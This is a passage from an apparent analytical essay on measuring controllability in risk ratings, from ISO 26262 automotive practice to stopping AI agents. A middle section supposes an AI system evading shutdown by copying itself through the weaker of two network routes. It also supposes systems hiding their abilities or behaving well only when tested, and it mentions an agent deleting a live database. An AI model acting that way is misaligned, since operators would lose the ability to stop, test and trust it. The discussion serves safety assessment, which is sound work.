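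Some of the rules also look wrong. If a pod can brake hard and is less than six metres and less than a second from hitting an obstacle, the rules give it a worse controllability class below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h. Precise rules can lead different groups to the same rating without making that rating correct, and Khastgir and colleagues left the validity of their rules for later work.

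Agreement was much higher in a narrower exercise. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial ratings of one type of car fault, unintended drive force from the motor. Two engineers reviewed each case after training together on the definitions and borderline examples. They agreed on about 90% of their annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. This figure also covers severity, exposure and written descriptions, so agreement on controllability alone may have been lower.

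Wu and colleagues also asked nine AI language models to rate the cases, and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The best score was 0.514 for severity but only 0.216 for controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers chose C1 because the driver had room to react, but a model chose C3, which raised the safety level from B to D. A crude rule based on whether a driver was present and how far away the other road user was scored higher on controllability than 13 of the 18 model-prompt combinations.

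Language models may get poor results because they are bad at judging what drivers can do, so those results do not prove that the concept is vague. Newer models may do better. For now, the results are a good reason to have an engineer check any controllability score a model assigns.

Evidence on AI systems is scarcer. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one level 96.7% of the time. The study did not cover the ability to stop a system, where a one-level difference would matter more because neighbouring controllability classes in ISO 26262 differ by a factor of ten in failure rate. Disagreements were concentrated on controls that were documented but had no separate evidence an assessor could inspect. Asking for test records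 should therefore also reduce disagreement about how well a system can be stopped.

Where raters can honestly disagree, self-interest can also influence the rating. Khastgir and colleagues say that cost always pushes the car industry towards lower safety levels, and Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from level D to level C halves the development effort. Because severity and exposure are largely fixed, as Ellims and Monkhouse argue, controllability is the obvious rating to adjust to reach a lower level.

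Ellims and Monkhouse used design to limit how hard a faulty wheel motor could pull a car to one side, so that the car would get no further than the edge of its lane. A lower score after such a change reflects a safer car, but a developer can also argue for a lower score without changing the car.

Engineers can bias the scores for the other factors too. Ellims and Monkhouse warn against "salami slicing", in which engineers divide driving into ever rarer situations until the exposure score falls. Controllability scores are easier to bias because fewer people have measured controllability. An assessor can limit this bias by accepting a lower score only when a design change or test result justifies it, although the motive to lower the score remains.

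### Systems that change their own controllability

Unlike a broken steering motor, a capable AI system might try to evade its operators' control. An estimate of its controllability could therefore become wrong after testing, even if the tests were fair.

Brown and Cox describe this problem in terrorism. If analysts estimate where attackers will strike and the attackers use that estimate to choose another target, the estimate can be less accurate than a random guess. They add that analysts cannot account for information that only the attackers have. Cox recommends working out the opponent's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind.

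Suppose a system could avoid shutdown by copying itself through a file-sharing account, which the company blocks 99% of the time, or through a supplier's network, which it blocks 60% of the time. A test that tries both routes equally often would give an average of 79.5%. But if the system can find the weaker route, the company will block it only 60% of the time. Improving the second route to 90% would raise the company's chance of blocking such a system to 90%, while improving the first to 99.9% would raise only the test average, and only slightly.

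The comparison with terrorists applies only to systems that search for gaps. Nothing suggests that the agent that deleted the live database was searching for them, so an average from realistic tests is reasonable for faults like that. An estimate of q can also go out of date if a system gains more access and permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them.

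Repeating the tests after every new permission accounts for known changes, but not for a system that hides what it can do or behaves well only when it suspects a test. No improvement in measurement resolves the objection for such a system. The assessor has to rely instead on the severity without intervention, or on limits that work whatever the system does, such as never connecting it to the payment network.

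### Whether control of AI is the right target

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who goes hungry after a great harvest because he cannot cook, so he controls his fields but not whether he eats. They argue that people can lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

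Chin and colleagues also discuss work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on a gradual loss of influence. In that account, economies, cultures and states each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work, and incentives keep the process going. A stop button does little about this. Suppose 1,000 banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, and each bank can switch its system off within a minute. A bank that did so alone would lose $5 million a year to its competitors, so none does, even if most customers and bankers would prefer people to make the decisions. Every system could still have a q of 0.99, because q measures whether a stop works when someone tries it, not whether anyone will try.

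This is a good objection to using q as a measure of human control in general, but a less convincing reason to replace q when rating a single agent. Control in this sense depends on whose goals are meant, so one agent might increase a manager's control while reducing her staff's. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control in their sense have long been possible. A flood or a strike could cause one too. A definition that broad is useful for finding risks but hard to turn into a score.

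An assessor can treat the slow loss of influence as a separate risk with its own evidence. For the banks, that evidence could include how many loan officers could still do the job, how often people overturn the system's decisions, and how much it would cost all the banks to change course together. A high q for each system should not lower the rating of this risk.

### How far the replies succeed

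Controllability is too vague to rank very different risks on a single score. This objection is much weaker when similar systems are compared on measured stopping times and success rates. Even then, a system may undermine its own tests, and a reliable way to stop it does not prevent a slow loss of human influence.

Measurement helps most with vague words and class numbers. Shinde and colleagues propose reporting measurements of a driverless car's fallback, including how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, alongside the car's ISO 26262 class. For an AI agent, an assessor could compare the time before serious harm with the time needed to stop the agent. If a fault would cause serious harm after 60 minutes and staff can stop the agent within 40, they have 20 minutes to spare. Two assessors can check those figures, which they cannot do with the word "controllable". But a company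 that has run no tests has no such figures to report.

Controllability can also serve as a minimum condition instead of a ranking score. For any agent able to do more than $1 million of harm, a company might require that the stop work in time in at least 90% of cases. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 29 successful tests in a row. The company could then rank the agents that pass by likelihood and unchecked severity, without multiplying classes.

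A minimum condition works better for deciding whether to use an agent than for deciding where to spend money, as does the rule that an untested stop earns no credit. Agents whose stops work 91% and 99.9% of the time both pass, but the first has 90 times the expected loss when the same harm is at stake. The required success rate should also rise with the stakes, since one failure in ten may be acceptable for a $1 million loss but not for a $10 billion one.

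Ranges show when the evidence cannot settle an order. Suppose three agents could each do $10 million of harm, and attempts to stop them succeed 80–95%, 85–99% and 20–50% of the time. Their expected losses per fault are $0.5–2 million, $0.1–1.5 million and $5–8 million. The third agent is clearly the worst, but the ranges for the first two overlap. The assessor should leave those two tied until better tests separate them, even if a manager wants a complete ranking, because any order chosen now would be partly a guess.

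Ranking only within one type of system makes comparisons fairer. If a company compares its own coding agents, which the same engineers monitor and stop in the same way, a mistake about how quickly those engineers respond will shift all the ratings in the same direction. Wu and colleagues found better agreement for a single type of fault, which also supports this approach. However, a government cannot use it to decide whether to worry more about an AI-made virus or an AI-caused blackout.

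Comparisons that broad work better when they show the effect of intervention instead of scoring it. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* plots 24 AI risks by how severe and how likely experts judge them to be. Each risk has one marker for the baseline and another for a scenario with mitigation, joined by a line. The chart has no controllability axis, and anyone who doubts that the mitigation would work can use the baseline marker. The length of the line doesn't measure controllability, because mitigation can include much more than stopping a system. The positions also still depend on the judgement of experts, who may disagree.
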